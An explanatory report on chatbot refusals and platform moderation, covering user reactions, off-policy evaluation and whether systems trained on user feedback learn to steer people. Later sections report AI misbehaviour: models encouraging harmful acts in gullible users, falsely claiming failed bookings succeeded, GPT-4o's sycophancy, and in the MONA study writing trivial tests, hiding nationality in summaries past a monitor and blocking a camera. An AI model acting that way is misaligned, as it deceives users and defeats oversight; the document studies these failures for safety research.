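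After a user refused outside help, the Claude models rarely mentioned it again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but almost never asked about safety once the subject had changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them.

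A script allows a fair comparison because every chatbot receives the same user messages, but it can't show which approach works because those messages don't change in response to what the chatbot says. If a chatbot asked why the user was reluctant to call a crisis line, the next message was still another prepared refusal or a change of subject to medieval history. A real person might have explained that they were afraid of the police arriving, agreed to call a friend or closed the app. The test therefore can't show whether a tenth recommendation persuades people or drives them away, or whether keeping someone talking makes them more or less likely to seek help later.

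### How far ratings can stand in for behaviour

Ratings are a poor basis for deciding whether to refuse. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when the motive for asking was harmful, and Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred a false answer to no answer. In both studies, the preferred reply could do more damage than the refusal. Someone outside the conversation, who gives no rating, may also be at risk.

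They are more useful for choosing between refusals that withhold the same information. Pasch found that people preferred longer refusals that engaged with their request, and a little behavioural evidence points the same way. Kireyev estimated that short refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 made users 16.6 points less likely to continue, while long ones made them 9.6 points less likely. But the model determined the length of each refusal, and it may have written more when the request was less serious. The users who stayed after a long refusal may also have been trying to get around it.

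A rating collected straight after a refusal can also miss how the user feels later. People in Tang's survey judged examples of refusals on a scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, giving an average of 3.49 out of 7 for the immediate psychological effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. They were guessing about other people's experiences, but their ratings agree with the account of the user who was angry at first and later grateful.

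No study here collected both ratings and later behaviour from the same people after a safety refusal, so we don't know how well the ratings predict the behaviour. The Reddit chatbot trial gives some reason for caution, since friendlier conversations there didn't lead to better behaviour afterwards. People who dislike a refusal can also react in opposite ways, such as leaving or sending the request five more times.

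A company could measure the connection without answering any dangerous requests. It would refuse the same requests as before and randomly vary only the wording, such as a flat refusal, one with an explanation or one that asks about the user's purpose. It would ask some users for a rating and track all users for several weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which wording each person had seen would then judge whether the refusal was a mistake, whether the user reworded the request and what any later answer revealed. Users who switched to another chatbot would disappear from the logs, so the company would have to ask a sample of those who left where they went.

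## Can logged data show how users would react?

Platforms have records of how millions of people responded to moderation, and studying those records is cheaper and safer than trying a new policy on live users. Whether the records can show how people would respond to a different policy depends mainly on how the platform chose its interventions under the old one.

### What each kind of data can show

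| Data | What it contains | What a platform can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled messages | Messages and whether each one breaks a rule | How to recognise a violation |
| Logs from a fixed rule | One intervention for each kind of message, and what followed | How users react to what the rule already does |
| Logs with some random choices | Several interventions for the same kind of message, and what followed | How reactions differ between interventions |

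Suppose a platform's fixed rule warns the author when a message scores between 0.5 and 0.8 for toxicity and removes the message when it scores higher. The log shows how often people offend again after each intervention. But the removed messages were more toxic, so a higher rate after removals could be due to the people who wrote them rather than the removals. More data doesn't help, because the rule never issues a warning for a message that scores 0.9. The one-step weighting described earlier doesn't help either, because it can only reweight outcomes that are in the log.

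*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows what happens when training ignores this gap. The weighted average adds up only the rewards in the log, so an untried action contributes 0. If rewards run from −1 (most harmful) to 0 (harmless), an untried action is therefore scored as harmless. In the paper's example, a good policy has a true average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7, and the bad one chooses untried actions 60% of the time. Suppose those actions always earn −1 and its other actions earn −0.25 on average. The true average is 0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × −0.25 = −0.7, but the estimate from the log is 0.4 × −0.25 = −0.1. Both policies get the same estimate, so training can't distinguish them, even with unlimited data. Adding 1 to every reward would instead make untried actions look as bad as possible.

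### Weighting a whole conversation

If the old policy chose partly at random and the platform recorded the probabilities, the log can also show how people would react to a different sequence of decisions. Let *h*ₜ be everything that has happened in a conversation when the system makes its decision at turn *t*, and *a*ₜ the action it takes. The probability of the whole conversation is a product of two kinds of terms: the probability of each user message given what came before it, and the probability of each action given *h*ₜ. Dividing the conversation's probability under the new policy π by its probability under the old policy μ cancels the user terms, because people react to the same history in the same way whichever policy produced it. What remains is the conversation's weight:

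*W* = [π(*a*₁|*h*₁)/μ(*a*₁|*h*₁)] × [π(*a*₂|*h*₂)/μ(*a*₂|*h*₂)] × … × [π(*a*_H|*h*_H)/μ(*a*_H|*h*_H)],

where *H* is the number of turns. The platform doesn't need a theory of why people reword, escalate or leave. If removals lead people to disguise their insults, conversations with many removals contain those disguises, and a policy that removes more gives these conversations more weight.

The weakness of this method is that it needs a lot of data. Suppose a platform tosses a fair coin at each of 10 turns to choose between a warning and a removal, and wants to evaluate a plan that warns three times and then removes every message. A turn that matches the plan has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and a turn that doesn't has a ratio of 0. Only 1 conversation in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches at every turn, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 98 match and the rest get a weight of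 0. If half of those 98 users offend again, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. For a single decision, about 50,000 conversations match, and the margin is 0.4 points.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that uses more of the log. It weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later ones can't have affected it. To estimate the harm at turn 3, the platform needs to match only three decisions, and 12,500 conversations do. This doesn't always solve the problem. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that the variance of the whole-conversation method grows exponentially with conversation length. The variance of the turn-by-turn method grows much more slowly in some settings, but it can also grow exponentially.

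Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, suggest making fewer decisions. If the platform tosses the coin once every five turns and keeps to the result in between, a 10-turn plan involves only two tosses, and 25,000 of the 100,000 conversations match. But the log can then evaluate only plans that also keep to one action for five turns. Turns where the old and new policies act the same have a ratio of 1, so they don't make the evaluation harder. If a social media user writes hundreds of messages but faces only two borderline decisions, only those two matter.

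Small changes in policy are also much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chose one of the two actions 60% of the time at every turn instead of 50%, no conversation would have a weight above 6.2, and the 100,000 conversations would be about as informative as 68,000 collected under the new policy. Logs of randomly chosen actions can therefore show the effect of a policy change that is slight or affects only a few turns, but rarely one that is large and affects many turns.

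The method is harder to apply if nobody recorded the probabilities. Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate them in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which studied a chatbot that gave health advice to seven students. They used 280 rated replies to compare policies for when the chatbot should use tools such as web search. Always using a tool had the highest estimated average reward, but it appeared to make things much worse for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so the result isn't reliable evidence about those people, though it is a reminder that the policy with the best average could still harm some users. Ozolcer and Bae also weighted each turn separately and don't claim to have measured long-term effects.

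### Learning values instead of matching plans

Offline reinforcement learning usually estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward the system can expect after taking it, so that it doesn't have to match whole conversations. The calculation starts at the last turn with the average result of each action. At the turn before, it adds each action's immediate reward to the value of what the policy would do next, and it repeats this step back to the first turn.

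In the coin-toss example, suppose the number of turns so far is the only part of a conversation's history that matters. The platform then has to estimate 20 averages, one for each combination of turn and action, from about 50,000 observations each. The calculation can combine an early turn from one conversation with a later turn from another, so no single user needs to have gone through the whole plan.

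The large reduction in the data needed depends on the assumption about what matters. If people whose first message was removed stay angry for the rest of the conversation, averages that ignore the first turn will be wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that value estimates are biased when the description of the situation omits something that affects the future, whereas the weighting method doesn't need such a description. A language model can be given the whole text of a conversation, but not the user's mood or an argument they are having elsewhere.

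*Iterative Policy Optimization* applies value estimates to chatbots. It trains a model to predict the total future reward of each candidate reply, then uses that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. The chatbot learns to account for later turns without a simulated user in the training loop. But the method gathers new conversations between rounds of training, so it has a chance to correct mistakes that it couldn't correct by training on a single old log.

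Untried actions remain a problem because a model can only guess their value from similar cases. Training favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick those whose value was guessed too high. The error then spreads to the estimated values of earlier turns. Developers therefore use cautious training methods, and Sachdeva and colleagues compare several of them for single decisions. One bans every action that the old policy never took in that situation. This prevents the error, but it also rules out an action that worked well on many similar messages. Another assigns estimated rewards to untried actions, and these estimates can be deliberately pessimistic. They found that limiting how often the new policy may choose untried actions was particularly effective.

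For example, suppose the log shows that 25% of people offend again after the usual warning, give or take 1 point, and a model predicts 20% for a new wording, give or take 12 points. A cautious method uses the worst case for the new wording, 32%, and so keeps the old one. This protects users from a bad guess, but if the new wording is better, the platform will never find out from its log.

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) takes a simpler approach and trains a chatbot to imitate recorded conversations, giving more weight to those that earned a high reward. It acknowledges that the quality of the recorded data is critical. The experiments used conversations simulated with different amounts of randomness to add variety, so they don't show how well the method would work on a log of real people under one fixed policy.

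Another option is to learn a simulator from the log and run the new policy in it, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does for agents based on language models. This avoids very large weights and doesn't require the old policy's probabilities. In moderation, however, no data would support the simulated reaction to an intervention missing from the log. The simulator would still produce a complete and plausible conversation, which could hide this problem.

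### Predicting reactions from a user's history

Some researchers have tried to predict how users will respond to moderation from their earlier behavior. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024) studied 16,540 users of communities that were among the roughly 2,000 Reddit banned at once in June 2020. They calculated 142 features for each user, such as how often they posted and how toxic their comments were, and trained models to predict who would stop using Reddit immediately after the ban.

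The best model had an overall F1 score of 0.914, which here means it classified about 91% of users correctly. But only 14.9% of users left, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been right 85% of the time. The F1 score for users who left is more informative. It was 0.695, which combines the share of leavers the model found (74%) with the share of its predicted leavers who did leave (66%).

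The model did worse on communities it had not seen. Tessa, Cima and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 communities and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each community. On average, it classified 78% of users correctly, and its F1 score for leavers fell to 0.41. They describe these results as encouraging. For r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest community, the model classified only about 37% of users correctly. Judging from the published figures, about 9% of those users left, so a prediction that nobody would leave would have been correct for about 91% of them.

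Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't show how the ban affected users. Reddit closed these communities for everyone, so the data includes no comparable users whose communities stayed open. The most useful feature was whether a person's posting elsewhere on Reddit was already rising or falling, which suggests that the model partly identified people who were becoming less active anyway. To choose an intervention, a platform needs to know how much it would change users' behavior. Suppose one user has a 60% chance of leaving with or without a ban, while another has a 30% chance with a ban and 5% without. The ban raises only the second user's chance of leaving, even though the first is more likely to leave.

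Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, used 753 features to study 16,828 users affected by the same ban. They looked at changes in activity, toxicity and the variety of communities people took part in. For each, they estimated what share of a group would fall into each of five categories, from a large decrease to a large increase, rather than predicting what each person would do. A change of more than 55% counted as large. To make the test demanding, they drew groups of 500 users so that the mix of reactions varied widely from group to group.

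A small set of features was useful for all three outcomes, while many others added little. Changes in variety were the hardest to estimate. A platform could use group forecasts to plan for a large ban, for example by preparing for some people to become more hostile, as a minority did after this ban. But it couldn't use a group forecast to decide which users to treat differently, and this one covers only one intervention.

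### From one intervention to another

A platform considering a new intervention would like to predict how users will respond from their reactions to an old one. Reddit's treatment of r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump supporters, gives some idea of how well this might work. Reddit quarantined the community in June 2019, which made it harder to find, and restricted it further in early 2020. In *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), Trujillo and Cresci compared what its most committed members did elsewhere on Reddit after each step with a forecast based on their earlier behaviour.

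| Activity elsewhere on Reddit | After the quarantine | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | −0.9% (no clear change) | −33.2% |
| Comments | −17.9% | −6.6% (no clear change) |
| Share of comments that were severely toxic | −2.1% | +3.3% |

In the second response, new posts fell by a third and toxicity rose. A prediction based on the first response would have been little change in new posts and slightly less toxicity. The rise in toxicity wasn't simply due to the protests after the killing of George Floyd, because toxicity rose about as much in a shorter period that ended before the protests began.

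The comparison doesn't isolate the type of intervention. The restriction came after the quarantine, so it affected people who had already stayed through one penalty, and some members moved to their own new site around then. A restriction without an earlier quarantine might have had a different effect. Still, predictions failed here within one community on one platform, which is an easier case than predicting responses to a chatbot's refusal from reactions to a Reddit ban.

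Cerulli and colleagues note that earlier prediction studies typically cover one type of intervention or one platform. They propose using their dataset of 25 interventions to test whether models work across types. For example, a researcher could train a model on quarantines and test it on bans. The dataset consists mostly of those two types and has no warnings, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether responses to either type predict responses to a warning. It also lacks control groups, although researchers could add similar communities that Reddit left alone.

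### When users affect one another

The methods described so far treat each user's conversation as separate, which is reasonable for most private chats with a chatbot. On a social platform, people read and answer one another, so an intervention against one person can change what others write. In Facebook's short threads, most of the violations that a deletion prevented would have come from people other than the author.

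An experiment that randomises individual users can miss a warning's effect on other people in the thread. Suppose a warning prevents, on average, 0.1 later violations by the person who receives it and 0.8 by others in the thread. If each thread contains equal numbers of users from the test and control groups, both groups benefit equally from the calmer conversation. Comparing them shows a reduction of 0.1 and misses the other 0.8. Analysing logs can miss it too if the platform looks at each user's messages without the rest of the thread.

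### When the labels change too

A reward for moderation often depends on other people's judgments, such as abuse reports or votes, and those judgments can also respond to policy. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on Community Notes, where volunteers add context to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm publishes notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. In September 2022, the platform began scoring raters by how often they agreed with the final result, and new contributors needed a high enough score to write notes.

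The share of raters aligned with the majority viewpoint then rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and the share aligned with the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. New raters alone don't explain the change, because among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after it, the correlation between their usual viewpoint and their ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The platform's model also had a 76% higher error when predicting the following week's ratings.

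Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that people moved their ratings towards the result they expected. In their model, a rating is a weighted average of a person's own view and the expected consensus. If the weights are equal, someone who would honestly give a note 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8 gives it 0.5. The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it, because every rater faced the new rule and the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time.

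If the explanation is right, ratings from before and after the change don't measure quite the same thing. A moderation system trained on both could treat raters' caution as agreement. This also weakens one argument for judging each message separately, that labels stay valid when the platform changes its interventions. They stay valid only if raters have no reason to change their answers. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose trusting raters whose ratings are consistent, even if they disagree with the majority. In a test on past data, this reduced the median prediction error by 28%, but the test didn't show how raters would behave if the platform adopted the method.

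### Collecting better data

A platform can design its moderation so that future logs include data missing from the current ones. The best design depends on what the platform wants to learn.

| Design | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise a small share of decisions | How does one decision affect what this user does next? | Too little data about sequences |
| Compare messages just above and below a threshold | What does the stronger intervention do to borderline cases? | Nothing about cases far from the threshold |
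| Randomise whole communities | What is the effect on everyone, including people who only read the thread? | Far less precise |
| Randomise repeatedly for the same user | How does the effect change with repetition? | Inconsistent treatment, and effects that carry over |

Randomising a small share of decisions is the simplest way to fill a gap in the log. If a platform has a million borderline messages a month and randomises 1% of them between a warning and a removal, each group has 5,000 authors. If about 25% of authors reoffend, the platform could measure the difference in reoffence rates between the groups to within 1.7 percentage points. It can concentrate these trials on interventions missing from its records and use the log for the rest. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) studies how to combine logged data with new trials.

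Randomising a small share of moderation decisions provides little data about sequences of actions. If the platform follows its usual policy 99% of the time and otherwise chooses between two actions by coin toss, it takes the less favoured action 0.5% of the time. Only 1 conversation in 40,000 would contain that action at two particular turns.

Comparing messages on either side of a threshold, as the Facebook study of deletions did, requires no deliberate randomisation. It is the main exception to the rule that logs from a fixed policy can't compare interventions. The comparison can't show what a warning would do after a serious threat, or what would happen if the threshold were much lower. It also fails if people can control their scores precisely. If many users tone their posts down to the limit, as in the model by Ahmadi and colleagues, the people just below the threshold will include many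 who know how the filter works and might therefore behave differently afterwards.

To measure effects on other people, a platform has to randomise threads or whole communities, which makes the estimates much less precise. If an experiment covers 200 communities of 500 users each, and people in the same community are only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.02, the 100,000 users provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Many people also belong to several communities, so some will experience both policies. Trujillo and Cresci found it difficult to choose a control community for r/The_Donald partly for this reason. Among the 15 banned communities that Tessa, Cima and colleagues studied, most shared few users, but two shared about three quarters of their users with a third community. An experiment could put communities that overlap this much in the same group.

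Randomising the intervention each time a user reaches a decision point shows how reactions change with experience. Twitter's prompts became less effective with repetition, but each person in that trial stayed in one group throughout. If Twitter had randomly decided whether to show a prompt at every qualifying reply, it could have compared people who had already seen the same number of prompts and measured the effect of one more. This design also produces the random sequences that conversation weighting needs. However, each result depends on the mix of earlier interventions in the experiment. Users may also think it unfair if a platform warns them for one insult and removes the next, which could change how they behave.

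### When a platform shouldn't randomise

Randomisation is easiest to justify when each option would be acceptable and the platform doesn't know which is better. A rule in the simulation by Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues could help identify such cases. Each intervention has a range of severity for which it is proportionate, and the ranges can overlap. If a warning were proportionate for severity scores from 0.3 to 0.7 and a removal for scores above 0.6, an experiment could randomise between them for scores from 0.6 to 0.7. The simulated moderator can choose a disproportionate intervention if it helps the platform enough, but an experiment should never go outside these ranges, because the benefit is still unknown.

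A platform shouldn't decide at random how to handle a credible threat, someone's home address or sexual material involving a child, and a chatbot shouldn't answer a random share of requests for help with an attack. The students who tested the health chatbot agreed to take part, and an ethics board approved the study, but the user's consent wouldn't be enough in these cases because other people, such as the target of a threat, haven't consented. The law may also require the platform to remove the content or to tell its author why it was removed.

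Platforms can still randomise the wording of notices and refusals, as in the chatbot trial suggested earlier. They will have no evidence of how someone who posts a death threat responds when it stays up with a warning, but knowing this would rarely change the decision to remove it.

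## Should a moderation system be trained to influence users?

Suppose a platform had all the data it needed to predict how each user would respond to each intervention. It could then train a system to minimise the number of messages the platform's filter flags over the following month. Training would reward the system for changing users' behaviour in any way that reduced that number, regardless of how it did so.

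In an invented example, a user writes 10 harmful and 90 harmless messages a month, and a filter flags all 10 harmful ones. The system chooses how to word its notices. A clear explanation has a 30% chance of persuading the user to stop writing harmful messages. A curt notice, repeated every time, has a 50% chance of driving the user away. A notice that quotes the words the filter caught has a 60% chance of teaching the user to disguise them.

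| Notice | Flagged messages prevented | Harmful messages prevented | Harmless messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Curt notice | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Quoting the caught words | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Training would favour the notice that quotes the words, although that notice prevents no harm. This could happen without anyone intending it, and quoting the words could even look like good practice, since it tells users exactly what they did wrong.

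A message-level bandit gets no extra reward for choosing that notice. This is the main safety argument for a short horizon, where the horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward the reward.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future data. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If the recommender learns only from immediate results, the incentive to drive readers away still exists but stays hidden, because nothing in training connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's readers.

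Krueger and colleagues tested how reliably a short horizon hides such incentives. In one simple game, a learner could take half a point now or give it up to gain a full point at the next step. A learner that considers only the current step should always take the half point, and ordinary short-sighted learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave up the half point. Each still trained only on immediate rewards, but the selection process favoured learners that gave up points now for more later.

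The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news service.

A moderation team would create a similar selection process if it trained several message-level policies, tried each on live users for a month and kept the one with the fewest flagged messages. In the example above, the team would keep the policy that quotes the caught words. A deployment-level bandit selects policies the same way, so the risk isn't limited to training on whole conversations. But choosing between five policies puts much less pressure on users than adjusting a model over millions of conversations, because a harmful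 strategy can be selected only if one of the five already uses it.

### When the system can change what people want

A platform might try to avoid the problem by rewarding what users approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this can fail when the system can change what users approve of. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in should therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

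A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others, so no horizon is safe in every case. In another example, clickbait gets a high rating today but makes the user distrust the service later. A system trained only on today's rating always chooses clickbait, while one trained over a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to produce rewards, but also reveals their long-term drawbacks.

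They also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a flaw in each. Using the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, while using the final ones puts no limit on how the system may change them. A stricter rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer to no intervention, but sometimes only doing nothing qualifies.

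Moderation raises the same difficulty. One user in Tang's interviews was angry about a refusal at first but came to accept it. Rewarding a system based on users' later opinions would encourage refusals like that one, but it would also encourage wearing people down until they stopped objecting.

### Targeting the users who respond

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from users' approval. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points and covered emotional support, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky behaviour. After each round of ratings, they updated the model and collected new conversations with it.

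Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted approval for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking failed, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and gave a better rating.

In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues then made only 2% of the emotional-support users behave this way, and gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated the other 98% normally. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity.

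The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the emotional-support conversations. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model reduced some problems, but in the booking task it led the trained model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

The experiment supports one part of the argument against training on users' reactions by showing that a system can learn whom to target. In moderation, the targets might be people who leave easily, such as the first-time offenders on Roblox who played less after a longer suspension. The experiment weakens another part of the argument, because the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns didn't make it much worse, perhaps because that training was unstable. A short horizon is therefore little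 protection when the immediate reward comes from the user being influenced.

The researchers also used simulated users and chose situations where they expected trouble. The results show what a model can learn from this kind of reward, but not how often this happens in real products.

### What happened with real users

Meta tried a similar reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a heart. About 0.1% of messages do. They then trained a larger Llama model on this reward along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more.

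The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and when the weight on hearts was too high, the model began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor also gave some valid refusals low scores, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Training a moderation system only on hearts would have rewarded it for not refusing.

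OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

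The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later. A deployment-level bandit rewarded with the same ratings would also have chosen this update. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage the ratings caused.

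In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps only if the long-term measure is good. According to The Decoder's account of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. People may return every day because a chatbot is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

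Later models are still sycophantic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two topics that were exceptions to the general pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes. A reward model can learn a bias towards agreement from people's ratings, and stronger training against that model can then amplify the bias.

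### Ignoring influence doesn't remove it

Every moderation rule influences users, and warnings are meant to. Later effects like those of Twitter's prompts and Facebook's deletions still happen when the reward leaves them out, but training then doesn't select for the good ones or against the bad ones. A message-level system might send the curt notice simply because its reward is the same for every wording.

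Krueger and colleagues agree that influence isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. They also distinguish removing an incentive to change people's minds from adding an incentive to keep them unchanged. People should still be able to change their views after hearing a good argument.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about means. A reward for later behaviour specifies a result and lets the system find a way to produce it. A platform could limit the options by having people approve a list of notices and using long-term results only to choose among them. This would rule out the curt notice, but reviewers might well approve the one that quotes the caught words. It would also prevent the system from inventing a better notice than any on the list.

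### How much steering is going on?

The distinction between learning and steering helps to locate the influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write φ for the model now in use and θ for a possible replacement, and split the replacement's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, which learning reduces, and the bracketed term is the effect of steering. In the earlier deterrence example, the stricter filter did slightly worse than the old one on current traffic, so its whole benefit came from steering. But the bracketed term would be the same whether people had accepted the rules or left.

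Performative power measures how far a platform could steer people if it chose to. Let *z*(*u*) be user *u*'s behaviour now, such as posts per week, and *z*_f(*u*) what it would be if the platform took action *f*. For each possible action, take the expected distance between the two and average it over all users. The platform's performative power is the largest of these averages:

P = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

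Distance measures the size of each user's change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. If a new policy led half of all users to write two more posts a week and the other half two fewer, average posting would stay the same, but the average distance would be 2. A randomised trial that compared only group averages would not detect these changes. Such a trial gives a minimum for performative power, because individual changes may be larger than the difference between group averages, and an untested action may have a stronger effect.

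The measure also gives an upper bound on what a platform can gain by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the gap in performative risk between a model trained on current data and the best possible model is at most a constant times P. If P is zero, the platform can improve only by learning. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, two perfectly interchangeable services have none, and personalisation increases a platform's power. Players who leave Roblox may lose touch with friends there, so Roblox could have more power over its users than a chatbot with several close competitors.

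Researchers have used the idea to study web search. In an experiment with a browser extension, consistently moving the top result down diverted up to 66% of its traffic. The calculation assumes that one user's behaviour doesn't affect another's, which is reasonable for search but often false for moderation. A high value indicates that much depends on the operator's choice of reward. It doesn't show that a platform is doing harm, because a warning that teaches people the rules and a penalty that silences them can both produce a high value.

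### Letting an overseer judge the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep a short horizon without ignoring long-term effects. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training considers one step at a time, and the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must estimate this without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer now.

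The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning part of its reward by passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let success at writing the program affect how the model was trained to write tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

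In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The third task was a small grid game in which a system could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. The system learned to block it with ordinary training but not with MONA.

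The protection depends on how the overseer forms its estimates. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job and the approval was based on the result's score. The system again learned to signal nationality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with trained models. According to the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA led to none and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best trained overseer also prevented cheating, but the system completed the task in only 11.9% of runs. Heath used much less training than the original experiment, so the low figure may be a poor guide to what a trained overseer could achieve.

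A reviewer could judge whether each moderation notice is likely to help its recipient follow the rules. The reward would depend on that judgement and not on the user's actual response, so the system couldn't learn by trial and error that annoying people reduces flagged messages. However, it would repeat reviewers' mistakes and miss good approaches that they fail to recognise. For example, a reviewer would probably have preferred the friendlier chatbots in the Reddit trial, although they worked no better.

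MONA doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, including sycophancy. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, because the risks didn't yet justify the loss of performance. They designed it for systems whose strategies people can't understand well enough to check. A moderation policy that chooses from a few fixed notices is much easier to check, while a chatbot that writes its own replies is closer to the systems they designed MONA for.

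### Measuring without training

A platform can also measure long-term effects without including them in the training reward. It could run a trial for several months, recording how many users leave, what complaints they make and how reviewers judge their messages, and then let staff decide whether to keep the policy. If fewer messages were flagged because users had learned to disguise violations, reviewers could find out before the platform used the policy more widely.

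After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted part of this approach by promising to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when live test results looked good. The decision then depends on someone being willing to overrule those results, which OpenAI had failed to do in April.

This approach is slow, and it can't teach a system how to treat each user. Staff can also reintroduce selection by trying dozens of policies and always keeping the one with the best figures, which is what Krueger and colleagues' selection process did. They can reduce this risk by asking why a policy worked before adopting it.

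Outsiders can rarely check the results. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that large platforms routinely experiment on their users but seldom let academic researchers do so. Exceptions include Meta's research collaboration on the 2020 US election and trials of moderation tools with Twitter and Reddit.

### Putting the side effects into the reward

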